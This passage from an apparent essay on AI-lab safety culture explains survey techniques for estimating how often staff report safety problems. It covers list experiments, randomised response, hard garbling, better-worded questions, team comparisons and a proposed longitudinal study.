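A survey run by an employer could easily meet all four conditions. An engineer who kept quiet about a failed test might expect her manager to guess who she is and think less of her. Even if she trusts that the survey is anonymous, she may not want to admit to herself that she stayed silent.

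A list experiment hides individual answers by asking people only how many statements on a list are true of them. A lab could randomly split its staff into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I worked from home last week". The other sees the same four plus "I saw a serious safety problem this year and told nobody who could act." If the first group averages 1.50 true statements and the second 1.58, the fifth statement is true of about 8% of staff.

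A list experiment protects respondents' privacy but gives a much less precise estimate than a direct question. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 people, a direct question has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points and a list experiment about 4.1. The list experiment would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. With 1,000 people, a list experiment gives the better estimate only if bias shifts the direct answers by more than about 5.5 points.

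A survey in Kenya shows how noisy the results can be. Researchers used one list to estimate how many people had received money from a party or politician during the 2007 election campaign, and another to estimate how many had voted for one because of such money. The counts that Blair and colleagues reproduce imply about 20% for the first and 24% for the second. The true share can't be higher for the second, because only people who received money could have been swayed by it. But each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

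Blair and colleagues also compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same topics. The bias was usually under 10 percentage points. People understated vote buying by about 8 points on average and overstated support for authoritarian governments by 14, while questions about prejudice showed almost no bias. Across the topics where researchers expected overstatement, the bias averaged 12 points. None of the main topics involved reporting an employer. If the bias is about as large for that topic, and 90% of a lab's staff said they would report a problem but only 40% of those who saw one did, most of the gap would have to come from people who sincerely misjudge themselves.

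Randomised response protects people by adding chance to their answers. In one version, each person secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 regardless of the truth, and answers honestly on any other number. If 40% of all answers are "yes", the true share is (0.40 − 0.333) ÷ 0.667, or about 10%. In studies where researchers already knew the truth, people gave wrong answers 38% of the time on average with randomised response and 49% with other methods.

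Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, argue that neither method suits regular use by an employer, because both rely on people to follow the instructions. A frightened employee who rolls a 1 may still say "no", and once many people do that, a "yes" looks suspicious again.

Researchers tested a method called hard garbling, in which the survey software turns a random share of answers into complaints, in phone surveys of 2,245 workers at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. When asked directly, 1.5% of workers said their supervisor had physically harassed them and 1.8% reported sexual harassment. Hard garbling raised these figures by 290% and 271%, after correcting for the complaints the software had added. Reports of threats rose by 45%, from 9.9%.

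Suppose a lab set the software to change 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and 26% of the recorded answers were "yes". The true share would be (0.26 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 7.5%. Fewer than a third of the recorded complaints would be real, so a manager who saw one could not assume that the employee had complained. For the same reason, the lab couldn't use the survey to investigate a particular complaint and would still need an ordinary reporting channel.

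AI engineers have more bargaining power than garment workers, so they may be less afraid to answer directly. But the experiment shows that fear can keep the number of complaints low. A lab could easily run the same comparison by giving each version of the survey to half its staff.

### Rewriting a weak question

A typical staff survey might include the statement "I would speak up if I had a serious safety concern", with answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It doesn't define "serious" or "speak up", and the respondent can imagine a case in which the manager is grateful. The following set would be more useful:

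1. In the past 12 months, did you see evidence that someone had skipped, failed or misreported a safety evaluation that a release depended on? (Yes / no / not sure)
2. Thinking of the most recent case, whom did you tell? (Nobody / a colleague who couldn't act on it / my manager / the safety team / senior executives or the board / someone outside the company)
3. As far as you know, how many other people had seen the same problem?
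4. What happened after you told someone? (They fixed it / they explained why it wasn't a problem / I heard nothing / I was treated worse)
5. Suppose you found a failed evaluation a week before a release and your manager wanted to go ahead. How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that you would tell someone with the power to delay the release within two days?
6. What is that person's job title?
7. If ten of your colleagues were in the same position, how many would tell someone?

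The first two questions give the reporting rate, and the third shows whether people are leaving problems for each other to report. Question 5 specifies the act, the deadline and the opposition, and its scale lets staff express doubt. Question 6 tests knowledge that staff can't easily fake. This knowledge matters because someone who plans to report but can't name anyone to tell may well miss the deadline. People may answer question 7 more frankly than question 5 because it isn't about them, though they can also be too cynical about their colleagues.

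The "not sure" option matters in question 1 because many safety problems are ambiguous. If 20 people say yes and 80 aren't sure, the lab's main difficulty may be that staff can't tell what counts as a safety problem.

### Comparing teams and tracking change

Even with these limits, a lab could use the survey to find its weakest team or to see whether things are getting better. Neither use requires accurate totals, and a bias that is the same everywhere cancels out in comparisons. If 50% of one team and 70% of another would really report, and both overstate by 10 points, the survey gives 60% and 80%, which is still a difference of 20 points.

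But fear may differ between teams. If the more frightened team overstates by 30 points, both teams score 80% and the results no longer show the problem. Boudreau and colleagues give a similar warning about harassment, because people may be most reluctant to complain in the workplaces where it is worst.

Comparisons of survey scores over time can fail in the same way. After a company fires someone who raised concerns, staff may become less willing to report concerns and less willing to admit this in a survey, so the score can stay level while the reporting rate falls. The score can also change because different people answer, for example after the most worried employees have resigned.

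A comparison is therefore most believable when:

- the questions, the organiser and the promises of anonymity are the same each time;
- similar shares of each team answer, and the lab tracks the same people where it can;
- nothing has happened that would make one group more afraid to be honest;
- the groups are large enough for the difference to stand out from chance.

The last condition rules out many comparisons. If a lab samples 40 people from each of two large departments and about 70% of each give a favourable answer, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 20 points. With 400 from each, chance could produce a difference of up to about 6 points. Even with 2,000 people in total, a list experiment can reliably detect only differences of more than 20 points.

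A lab might stop recording people's teams to reassure them, but in Bangladesh leaving out team names did not significantly increase reporting, and it would have hidden where the harassment was. With the names, the researchers found that most affected teams had only one victim, so an employer that waited for a second complaint before acting would have missed most cases. A lab could let an independent organisation hold the team names and publish only how widely the results vary.

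Questions about trust are the most worth tracking. If the share of staff who expect the safety team to act on a report drops from 80% to 50% in a year and the conditions above hold, the lab has reason to investigate, even though it can't tell who has lost trust or how many concerns will go unreported.

### A study that would settle more

None of this fully replaces a study that follows the same people from their survey answers to whether they later raise concerns. A university or another body independent of the labs could run one. It would ask staff at several labs about their values, intentions, loyalty and trust, then seal the answers. It would replace names with codes, and a separate custodian would keep the list matching the two. Employers would never see an individual's answers, and the researchers would publish their analysis plan before anyone looked at the results.

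Every six months, participants would say whether they had seen a problem and whom they had told. With participants' consent, the custodian would also match their codes to reports in the company's internal channels and, where the law allowed, to reports made to regulators. The researchers could then compare what people said beforehand with what they did.

Silent observers are the hardest people to find. The study could find some of them by checking the random sample of company records suggested earlier. For each failed evaluation or security lapse, reviewers would note who received the results and which of those people raised the matter, though someone who received a result may not have read or understood it.

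The survey would need more than the 85 observers calculated earlier for a correlation of 0.30. Treating reporting as a yes-or-no act lowers the expected correlation to about 0.24, which raises the number needed to nearly 140. If attitudes at the labs also vary only half as much as elsewhere, the number rises to about 520. If 5% of staff see a serious problem each year, five labs with 1,000 participants each would take about two years to yield that many observers. It would take longer if several observers saw the same problem, because colleagues influence each other.

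Asking people what they would do might change what they do. To measure this effect, the researchers could leave the intention questions out of the initial survey for a random half of the participants, then compare the two halves' reporting rates. They could also compare how much reporting varies between teams with how much it varies between people in the same team. If most of the variation is between teams, labs should focus on managers and reporting channels.

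The cheaper laboratory study described earlier could begin sooner. Fischer and Gollwitzer propose a fuller version, in which the same people would also answer questions about their past and play a game for money. Reporting in the game would cost them a little money, which is much less serious than risking a career.

The workplace study would face legal risks that the laboratory version avoids. A company in a dispute with a whistleblower might ask a court for the sealed answers, so the custodian would need legal protection or a fixed date for destroying the list of names. The researchers would also have to keep in touch with participants who leave their jobs.
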